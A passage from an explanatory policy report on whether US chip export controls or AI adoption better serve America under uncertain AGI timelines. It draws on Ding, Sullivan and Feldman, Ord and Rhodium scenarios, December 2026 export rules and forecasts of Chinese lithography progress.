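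The length of the contest matters most for chip controls. Ding warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and push it to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. He argues that if AI "does not make its mark until after at least a decade", these drawbacks matter more and the benefits matter less.

Suppose controls hold China back until 2031, when its own chips become good enough. If AI transforms military power in 2029, the United States has its advantage at the right time. If that happens in 2041, China has had ten years to build on an independent chip industry, and the United States has already used up its best means of pressure. The controls also do economic harm in the meantime. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* estimates their cost to companies across the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects damage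 to the companies' research budgets over the next decade. China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

Ding does not think that a long contest would favour China. Anthropic worries that China would put equally good models to better use, but Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". China has large cloud-computing companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Ding also says his forthcoming study shows that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its armed forces and civilian industry. He told The Wire China, more generally, that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. The cloud figures are good evidence about office software but weaker evidence about factories, where China has different strengths.

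### What China appears to be doing

Chinese AI companies are mostly fast followers. They let American companies pay for breakthroughs, then copy them quickly and cheaply. They also give away many open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. This has won them users in the United States. The American startup Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 with extra training to remove censorship.

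The Chinese government puts more emphasis on using AI than on building the most powerful model. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

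This could mean that Beijing expects a long contest, or that China lacks the chips for a short one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. But a shortage of chips cannot explain decisions that Beijing made years before the American chip controls. It made robotics a priority in its Made in China 2025 programme, launched in 2015, and in 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Beijing may have been planning for a long contest, or it may simply have wanted more productive factories.

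The cheap open models mostly came after the controls, and a shortage of chips explains them well. A company with few chips needs models that take little compute to train and run. It also gives up less by letting other people run its models on their own hardware, because it could not have served all those customers itself. It would build and release such models whether it expected AGI in 2028 or 2048.

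Some Chinese researchers are also looking for ways around the shortage. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has released AscendGYM, a test that makes it easier to use AI to write faster low-level software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, says that it will help China pursue its own form of recursive self-improvement. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so his reading fits his company's view of the competition.)

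Beijing has neither pooled the country's chips nor mentioned AGI in its main AI plan, which is the best evidence that it does not expect the next two years to decide everything. But this evidence would not reveal a secret programme or show what Chinese companies would do with more chips. Their executives complain about a lack of compute, so the companies would probably use any extra chips to train larger models. American planners should therefore be careful about treating China's present strategy as permanent.

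### Adoption and ability in 2026

The 2026 figures on business use support Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

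Lack of access explains little of this, because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Still, reaching a quarter of businesses within four years of ChatGPT's release is quick compared with electricity. The figures show that firms are slow to reorganise and profit from AI, but not that AI will need forty years.

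AI's ability to do paid work has risen much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

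Narayanan and Kapoor can explain much of this. Clients decide what to build before they write a freelance brief, so the index mainly measures execution, and AI still fell short on most projects. But a firm that already sends illustrations or data analysis to outsiders can send them to an AI without much of the reorganisation that slows adoption. If AI soon does most such projects well, the parts of the economy that already buy work by the piece could adopt it quickly.

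AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

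Narayanan said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That view is much harder to maintain after these proofs. His distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks that need judgment holds up better, because a computer can check a proof line by line. The two researchers also said in advance that no breakthrough in ability should count against their main claim, since they expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI. A sudden rise in the share of firms that profit from AI would be much stronger evidence against that claim.

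### The objection from recursive self-improvement

All of Ding's historical examples are technologies that could not improve themselves. The dynamo, for example, could not design a better dynamo or work out how to rearrange the factory. One reader of Ding's reply to Anthropic admired the book but objected that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will do both.

Ding devotes one paragraph to the objection from recursive self-improvement. He accepts that it could speed up both progress and diffusion, but points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to change their main job from programming to designing the environment the agents worked in. Ding infers that an entire economy or army would need a long time to make such changes. That is plausible, but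 it does not answer the objection, because recursive self-improvement can begin once a single AI company has reorganised, and the experiment shows a small team doing so successfully.

A test of whether AI can do research without clear right answers gives better evidence for delay. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. They also spent less than half of their budget for using AI models.

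Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. Kapoor and Narayanan are also well known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the work. But the failures help show how faster coding might produce only a modest gain. If AI speeds up half of the research process a hundredfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole process becomes just under twice as fast.

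Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimates that the company's overall progress has only about doubled in speed. The amount of code is a crude measure of useful work, but the difference suggests that other parts of research are holding progress back. Doubling the pace is still a large change, and AI may take over more of those parts as its judgment improves.

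Some delays would remain even if AI took over all AI research. Narayanan points out that developing a medical treatment often requires trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, which a better model would not simply eliminate. But such delays would do little to slow cyberattacks. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Anyone who sees a substantial chance of that before 2030 can still follow their advice on training and adoption, but has much less reason to loosen chip controls based on their argument.

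## The case for a strategy that works under many timelines

Strict chip controls look best if AI transforms military power within a few years, while training and adoption look best if the change takes decades. Some strategists think a government should look for policies that work tolerably well whenever AGI arrives, rather than bet on either forecast, and be ready to change its other policies as evidence comes in. It would still need some view of how likely different timelines are, but it would not have to settle on a date.

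The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general argument for a strategy that works under many timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He took Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and split it by US presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A president who planned only for the most likely term would probably be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their dates earlier, but they still spread the probability over several years.

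Ord worries that officials will treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. They would be like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. Waiting for a clearer forecast is no better, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AGI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hasty responses.

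### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, turned this attitude into a planning method. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Foreign Affairs published in January 2026, starts with three questions:

- Will AI advance to superintelligence, or level off for a long time while it is still strong at some things and weak at others?
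- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds. The table shows what they recommend in each.

| World | Export controls | Spending on frontier AI | Spreading American AI abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
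| 1. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | As tight as enforcement allows | Possibly a new Manhattan Project | No specific advice |
| 2. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | No specific advice | High, but no emergency programme | Selective, for allies and partners |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Buy time at best; useless if China has its own chips | High, with stronger defences to match | Keep the technology from rogue states and non-state groups |
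| 4. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | No specific advice | Stronger case for holding back, though risky | Move before China fills the gap |
| 5. No superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | Useful, if they do not hinder sales elsewhere | Sustained, below emergency levels | Push hard and early |
| 6. No superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | No specific advice | No specific advice | Share with partners, putting safety before speed |
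| 7. No superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Little benefit, possibly harmful | Match or exceed China's pace | A core part of foreign policy |
| 8. No superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | No specific advice | In line with expected revenue | The main contest, as it was with 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman give direct advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing. There, their advice depends more on how easily China can copy than on whether superintelligence is possible. Controls are worth having in both worlds where copying is hard, but they buy time at best where it is easy. People who base their views on chip policy on whether superintelligence is possible may therefore be focusing on the less important question.

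The value of American chip controls depends on why copying is easy. They achieve nothing if China has good chips of its own, but a chip shortage can still slow it down if it relies on distillation, theft or the spread of know-how. This helps to explain why Sullivan, in Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), called easy copying "totally credible" but still wanted strict chip controls. Sullivan's reason was that China has enough electricity, talent and data and lacks only computing power. Sullivan also helped to impose those controls, and so has a reputation at stake in them.

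Governments can partly choose which scenario they face. Tighter controls make copying harder. Beijing will decide whether to race based on how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it expects catching up to be, and American policy affects both judgments. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back.

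### What dates would add

Sullivan and Feldman consider whether superintelligence will come, but not when. They allow that AI might level off only "for a while", which makes two of their worlds hard to tell apart. If AI had stopped improving by 2031, a government might have no way to tell then whether progress had ended for good or would resume in 2040, and the advice for those two futures differs.

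Dates also change the answers to the other two questions. Suppose superintelligence is possible and China is racing. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, China will probably still be short of chips and find it hard to catch up. That is World One, which calls for the tightest possible chip controls. If it arrives in 2040, China may have spent nearly two decades building its own chip industry. That could be World Three, in which chip controls are useless and the best course is to strengthen defences against attacks that use AI.

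According to the Forethought essay, the White House considered the risk of strengthening China's chip industry when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. Ord points out that by 2035 a financial crash could have wiped out today's leading AI companies and China could have invaded Taiwan. The technology could also work differently, as it did nine years before Ord wrote, when there were no large language models.

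A simple fix is to allow three answers to the question about superintelligence: before 2030, during the 2030s, and later or never. That makes twelve worlds instead of eight, and it exposes a problem with the boldest recommendation, a new Manhattan Project. If the project began in 2027 and needed five years to build its power plants and data centres, but superintelligence came in 2029, the project could only have reassigned existing chips, people and electricity. Large new construction would help only in the versions of World One where superintelligence arrives in the 2030s or later, but the sense of emergency comes mostly from the early version.

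### Two versions of 2035

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, keeps the date fixed at 2035 and varies the policy. It describes two possible outcomes for the United States and a group of partners that includes the other G7 countries, South Korea and Taiwan. It starts from the premise that none of them alone can match China's factories and home market.

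In the "Winning" scenario, the United States and its allies combine their demand and production, with each specialising in what it does best. They keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks and agree on tariffs that rise automatically if China cuts off critical minerals. In "Game Over", Washington assumes that its technology will win on merit and that allies will accept dependence on it. The allies instead build expensive national systems, then quietly buy Chinese parts to make them affordable. China becomes the cheap and reliable supplier of networks, robots and AI services to much of the world.

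In the "Winning" scenario, the allies keep export controls to maintain a lead in the total computing power they can use, rather than to freeze Chinese chipmaking at its present level. They also speed up energy permits and share cheap power in return for access to compute. In "Game Over", China threatens to withhold minerals until Washington relaxes the controls. American firms' sales rise briefly before Chinese competitors take over the market, and by 2035 China has the equivalent of EUV lithography. Energy reform stalls, and a power shortage limits how many data centres the allies can build.

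Rhodium Group calls the two scenarios "a choice" and assigns neither a probability. They help identify long projects that need an early start, such as developing mineral supplies outside China, but are less useful for ranking those projects. Almost everything goes well in one scenario and badly in the other, so a reader cannot tell whether tariffs, energy reform or alliances made the difference.

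They also do little to test what happens if AGI comes early. Both end with countries competing over mobile networks, robots and supply chains, much as they do now. Neither includes recursive self-improvement, although Rhodium says elsewhere that leading AI companies have begun an early form of it. Among developments to watch, Rhodium lists the possibility that self-improvement could make the American advantage in compute more important, and the opposite risk that the AI boom cools and gives China time to catch up. A government that used only these scenarios would prepare well for a long contest but might not be ready for one decided quickly.

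### Why Europe might prepare before it is sure

Smaller powers face the same uncertainty with fewer resources. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judge that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They consider this possibility serious enough for European governments to act on, though they do not claim that any particular schedule is likely. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. If AGI came soon, Europe might have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight.

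The first proposed step is for the President of the European Commission to commission a preparedness report, due within about six months, before the EU commits to far-reaching policies. The report would be cheap, whereas hundreds of billions of euros in data centres and power plants could be wasted if AI development changes direction. With AGI possible in the 2030s, the EU may also have time for only a few large decisions, and little time to correct them.

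Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for early AGI builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows, while preparing for slow progress leaves Europe exposed if AGI comes early. This is convincing for expert staff and faster decision-making, but less so for data centres, because their chips soon fall behind newer ones. Negele and colleagues seem to recognise this problem, since one of the questions they set for the report is how Europe can avoid wasting money on premature preparation.

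A report also does little good if nobody acts on it. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year after its publication the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Europe may also have less time than they assumed. They used METR's older trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, to project that AI would complete half of month-long software tasks by 2031. At METR's latest pace, public models would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

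### How to decide without a date

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to begin with a base case, the world they think most likely, and to ask whether each major policy makes sense in it. Next, officials should look at the worlds in which the country has most to lose, even if those seem unlikely, and find ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes. They should prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, and be wary of any that would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds have changed, such as faster copying or a jump in Chinese spending on frontier models.

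Some policies pass these tests easily. Sullivan and Feldman expect compute, electricity, basic research, skilled people and allies to matter in most scenarios. Sarma and colleagues add technical experts inside government and the ability to test AI systems, which would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Few people oppose any of this in principle. Decisions are harder when a policy would help if AGI came at one date but hurt if it came at another.

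Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each policy on the evidence relevant to it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security policy should respond to what AI can do in tests and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until they begin losing jobs, provided that the programmes to deliver it are ready. Building up unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation, so a government that started only after mass layoffs would be too late.

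They also want governments to agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against responding automatically to such signs. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A trigger might work better if it required a named official to make a decision within a set time. On METR's trend, AI could complete tasks of two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027, so a government that wants such a rule has little time to write it.

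Chip bans and chip sales are both hard to undo fully. A president can lift a ban in a day, but if it has persuaded Chinese companies to design their products around Chinese chips, not all of them will return to American chips. If the United States sells chips instead, it cannot recall those already running in Chinese data centres. A limited sale of older chips, reviewed every year, keeps more options open than either a permanent ban or free trade, although it still gives China some computing power that it cannot easily get elsewhere.

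Ord thinks governments should prepare for early AGI more than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least ready if it comes early. Sarma and colleagues see the appeal of this reasoning but warn that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Premature rules do harm that is easy to overlook. They can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent.

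A government should also give more weight to futures it can still change. If AGI arrives in four months, almost nothing a legislature starts today will matter, however likely that future is. If it arrives in 2060, later governments will have time to correct many of today's mistakes, though not to make up for twenty years of training too few engineers.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented to illustrate the method. They show how much each policy would improve a country's position, compared with doing nothing, if AI transforms military and economic power early or late.

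| Policy (illustrative scores) | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Strict chip ban | +6 | −2 |
| Promoting adoption | +1 | +4 |

The scores assume that controls matter most in a short contest and adoption in a long one.

Let p be the probability of early arrival. On average, the ban is worth 6p − 2(1 − p), or 8p − 2. Promoting adoption is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. The two are equal when 11p = 6, so the ban is better only if early arrival is more than about 55% likely. Two officials who put the chance at 20% and 45% should both choose adoption, so they don't need to agree on the forecast.

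That threshold applies only if the government has to pick one policy. If it can do both, and neither weakens the other, it should promote adoption in any case. Adding the ban then adds 6 if AI arrives early and subtracts 2 if it arrives late, so the ban is worth adding whenever early arrival is more than 25% likely. Someone who expects a long contest but gives early arrival a 30% chance should therefore support both policies. Advocates of controls and advocates of adoption often write as if the two conflict, and the difference in thresholds is one reason to check whether they do.

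Lead times can reverse the result. Suppose early arrival is 60% likely, which favours the ban if the government must choose one policy. Now suppose that a third of that probability, 20 percentage points, falls too soon for either policy to take effect. That leaves 40 points of early arrival and 40 points of late arrival that matter to the choice. The ban is then worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, less than adoption at 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2. The most alarming part of the forecast, very early arrival, should not affect the choice because neither policy can change what happens then.

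Fear of looking foolish can also distort the decision. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord lists choosing the plan that minimises regret among the common mistakes. At a 60% chance of early arrival, with no delays, the ban is worth 2.8 and adoption 2.2. But an official who chose the ban would be 6 points worse off than with adoption if AI arrived late, while one who chose adoption would be 5 points worse off than with the ban if AI arrived early. Someone minimising their worst regret would therefore choose adoption and give up some expected benefit. Hedging against losing a war is different because the harm is real, and the scores should already include it.

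### Where hedging fails

Hedging can spread effort too thin. Suppose the government in the example can afford only half of each policy. Half of an adoption programme might deliver half the benefit, +0.5 early or +2 late. A half-enforced ban could deliver much less than half, because smugglers would use the gaps while China still built its own chips. If the half-enforced ban were worth +1 early and −2 late, the two half-policies together would score +1.5 early and 0 late. At even odds they would average 0.75, compared with 2 for the full ban and 2.5 for full adoption. Europe runs a greater risk of spreading its effort too thin than the United States, because it has less money and makes decisions more slowly.

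Ord proposes hedging across a whole government or research community and letting each part specialise. Some teams can prepare for AGI arriving next year while others work on treaties or institutions that need a decade. Long projects also lose less value than people assume. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that pays off in five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. If that project would do ten times as much good as a short one, it would still have far more expected value even with a 50% chance of being too late.

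Specialisation does not help when one person has to make a decision and can choose only one option. Sullivan and Feldman say that in World One, Washington would have to choose between putting AI development under a single secure organisation and keeping several companies in competition. Choosing one gives up much of the benefit of the other. Sullivan can recommend responding to technical uncertainty by investing in both language models and "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave, but the government cannot both centralise the industry and leave it decentralised. When the president has to make such a decision, he or she must rely on some estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, even a rough one.

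The most serious objection to the arithmetic is that the scores are guesses. If the ban were worth +3 in the early case instead of +6, early arrival would have to be more than 75% likely for the ban to beat adoption. If the ban did no harm in the late case, the threshold would fall to about 44%. Rhodium Group gives some reason to think the harm is small, since it expects Beijing to pursue its own chip industry however fast or slowly the allies tighten controls. Ding thinks controls speed up that effort, which would make the harm larger. Evidence on how Chinese chipmakers have responded to the controls since 2022 can settle that disagreement, which better AGI forecasts cannot do.

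## How long chip controls take to work and how long they last

Chip controls can stop a country from buying finished AI chips or from buying the machines that make them. A ban on chips affects a rival's AI within about two years, though smuggling, renting and domestic production gradually weaken it. A ban on machines takes about five years to matter, but China may need until the late 2030s to replace the best of them. The chip ban therefore suits shorter AI timelines, and the machine ban suits longer ones.

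### From a decision to a weaker model

Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, estimated in 2025 that an AI developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. A new limit on chip sales should therefore start to affect a rival's new models after 12 to 30 months, or around 2027 for a limit set in 2025. A shortage can affect services sooner, because a company needs chips every day to run the models it already has.

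Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work because a chip factory has to run short of machines before it makes fewer or worse chips. Grunewald expected machine controls introduced in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models one or two years later, around 2030. The ban on EUV machines gives this estimate some support. The United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale to China in 2019, and Grunewald thinks the effect on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was apparent by 2023. Controls on other inputs, such as chip design software and the fast memory that AI chips need, probably fall in between.

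New factories take even longer. Grunewald says construction takes two to three years in Taiwan and four in Arizona, while the researcher David Manheim counts five years from TSMC's announcement of its first Arizona factory, in May 2020, to the factory's first chips. Grunewald says designing a chip takes 18 months to two years. Manheim suspects it takes longer, because Nvidia has already published plans for a chip due in late 2028 and must have begun work on it years ahead.

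The table applies these delays to a decision made in January 2027.

| Decision in January 2027 | First effect on chip supply | First effect on new AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit sales of finished chips | During 2027 | 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Limit sales of chipmaking machines | Around 2030 | Around 2032 |
| Build a chip factory in Taiwan | 2029 to 2030 | 2030 to mid-2032 |
| Build a chip factory in Arizona | 2031 to 2032 | 2032 to mid-2034 |

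If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, all four decisions come too late to affect which country builds it. But the machine ban of 2019 and the chip ban of 2022 have had time to work, and they are why China is short of chips now. Someone with very short timelines should therefore care more about enforcing existing controls than about adding new ones.

The same delays apply when a government relaxes a control. Chips that reached a Chinese company in August 2026 would first contribute to new models in 2027 or early 2028.

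### Too late or beside the point?

In a 2025 post, Manheim argued that policy on chip production comes too late if timelines are short and matters little if they are long. If AI takes off before about 2028, nobody can build factories or power plants in time to change where the chips are. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1% to 5% a year to economic growth by 2030, models will spread everywhere and the countries that use them best will gain most. Manheim expected chips to go wherever they earn the most money. On this view, a ban works like a tax. It raises the price of chips in China and rewards smugglers but does not stop the trade.

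A commenter who works on chip export policy objected to treating timelines as simply short or long. The commenter argued that China could catch up substantially in chipmaking after 2035 but seemed much less likely to do so earlier, so controls could matter a great deal if AI transformed the world between 2025 and 2035. Controls could also help without stopping every chip, because with ten times as much compute as China, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. Compute also matters to people who care mainly about adoption, because every office and army unit that uses AI needs chips to run it.

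Manheim agreed that if AGI was two to six years away, it would matter a lot which companies had the technical lead. But Manheim doubted that controls would do much to change who led, since Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries. If AGI was very close, the most important task might be to prevent a loss of control over it, which would require countries to cooperate, and a fight over hardware would make that harder.

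Grunewald replied that renting is a poor substitute for owning. AI developers want certainty and control over how their chips are set up, and Chinese privacy law makes some uses of foreign data centres difficult. The American government could also cut off most rented computing, and in a conflict a government could seize the chips on its territory.

Manheim said this had substantially changed his view. He added a note to the post saying that export controls probably would matter, though policy on chip production still would not. He called the overall question "very much unclear" and asked for explicit models that connect each policy to a timeline.

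The distinction in Manheim's note is still sound. An Arizona factory started in 2027 cannot affect new models before about 2032, so it is useless in a short contest. A government can limit chip sales within weeks, which changes who gets the chips that Taiwan's factories already make. Manheim was also right that controls on chipmaking machines introduced in 2025 would do little for someone who expects the decisive events in 2029 or 2030.

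### What American rules allow in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but since January it has been willing to consider sales of weaker ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences for such sales by default, but now reviews each application on its merits.

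The chips can be exported to China only if they are on sale in the United States and the exporter shows that Chinese orders will not reduce the supply available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory must test samples in the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to a summary on JD Supra.

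Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the bureau still refuses, by default, exports of these chips to China from countries other than the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first. On 14 January President Trump put a 25% duty on imports of certain similar chips, and this duty can act as a charge on sales to China.

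The bureau has approved far more chips for China than have arrived there. Licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and the bureau approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips include some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

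The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Beijing, however, has held back much of the trade with its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but each company must keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

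If Beijing relented, the approved total would still be large, at over 17 times the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. The 3.4 million that companies asked for would reach the "millions of chips" that Amodei thought necessary for AI smarter than almost all humans, although any fixed number of chips becomes less valuable as the cost of training the best models rises.

In November the Trump administration acted against renting, one of the two workarounds Manheim had pointed to. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the case that drew attention to renting. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplied Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that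 month after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure American rules use to rate chips. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

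The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally removes most of Biden's AI diffusion rule. The new rule would probably also cover the chips that Beijing requires ByteDance and Tencent to keep abroad, so the two governments together may now block a trade that each partly allows.

These controls could still change, because the November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January. Chip policy has also reversed before. The diffusion rule lasted four months before officials stopped enforcing it, and H200 sales went from presumed refusal to nearly 900,000 approvals in about half a year. The ban on EUV machines has been much steadier, lasting from Trump's first term through Biden's and into Trump's second. A planner should therefore allow for the US ending a chip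 control long before anyone in China has found a replacement for the restricted chips.

### ASML's history as a guide to China's future

China will eventually need its own lithography machines to replace foreign supply. Low, Turner and Dean estimate when it will have them based on how long the same work took ASML (*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, AI Futures Project and The Substrate, 2026).

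They forecast two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. Immersion machines shine light through a layer of water to focus it more finely, and "7 nm" names a generation of chip manufacturing. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips, while 7 nm is still China's most advanced generation in volume production. The second is commercial use of Chinese EUV machines for 5 nm chips or better. The first milestone would let China make many more AI chips without foreign machines, and the second would let it make much better ones.

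One of the two methods estimates when China will reach commercial 7 nm production with its own DUV machines by adding the time the global industry took to the year China's effort began. The industry took 30 years to get from the first experimental DUV machine, in 1988, to commercial 7 nm production. SMEE, for a long time China's leading lithography company, began in 2002, which gives 2032. Counting from each company's first machine instead gives 2038, because ASML shipped its first DUV machine 27 years before TSMC reached 7 nm, and SMEE made its first comparable machine in 2011.

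The other method compares China's best machine with an older ASML machine of similar quality. In 2025 Yuliangsheng, a young company with links to Huawei, reportedly had a prototype about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of making 7 nm chips eight years after 2007, and TSMC was making those chips commercially after 11 years. At the same pace, China would reach these two stages in 2033 and 2036.

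The EUV dates come from the same two methods. The global industry took 23 years to get from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to commercial 5 nm production in 2020. China's effort began either in 2015, with the Made in China 2025 plan, or in about 2021, when Huawei and others stepped it up. In 2025, China completed an EUV prototype that resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

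| Milestone | Counting from the start of the effort | Matching the best Chinese machine |
|---|---|---|
| DUV machines making 7 nm chips commercially | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines making 5 nm chips commercially | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Low and colleagues treat these dates as a starting point and would want strong reasons for any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s. Their sample is a single company, and the first method relies on the number of years since a company started, which appears to be a poor guide to how close it is. SMEE has worked on lithography for more than two decades and still has no commercial immersion machine, while Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, had an immersion machine in testing at SMIC by 2025. Matching machines seems more reliable, though it depends on press reports about a secretive project.

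### Why the dates could move

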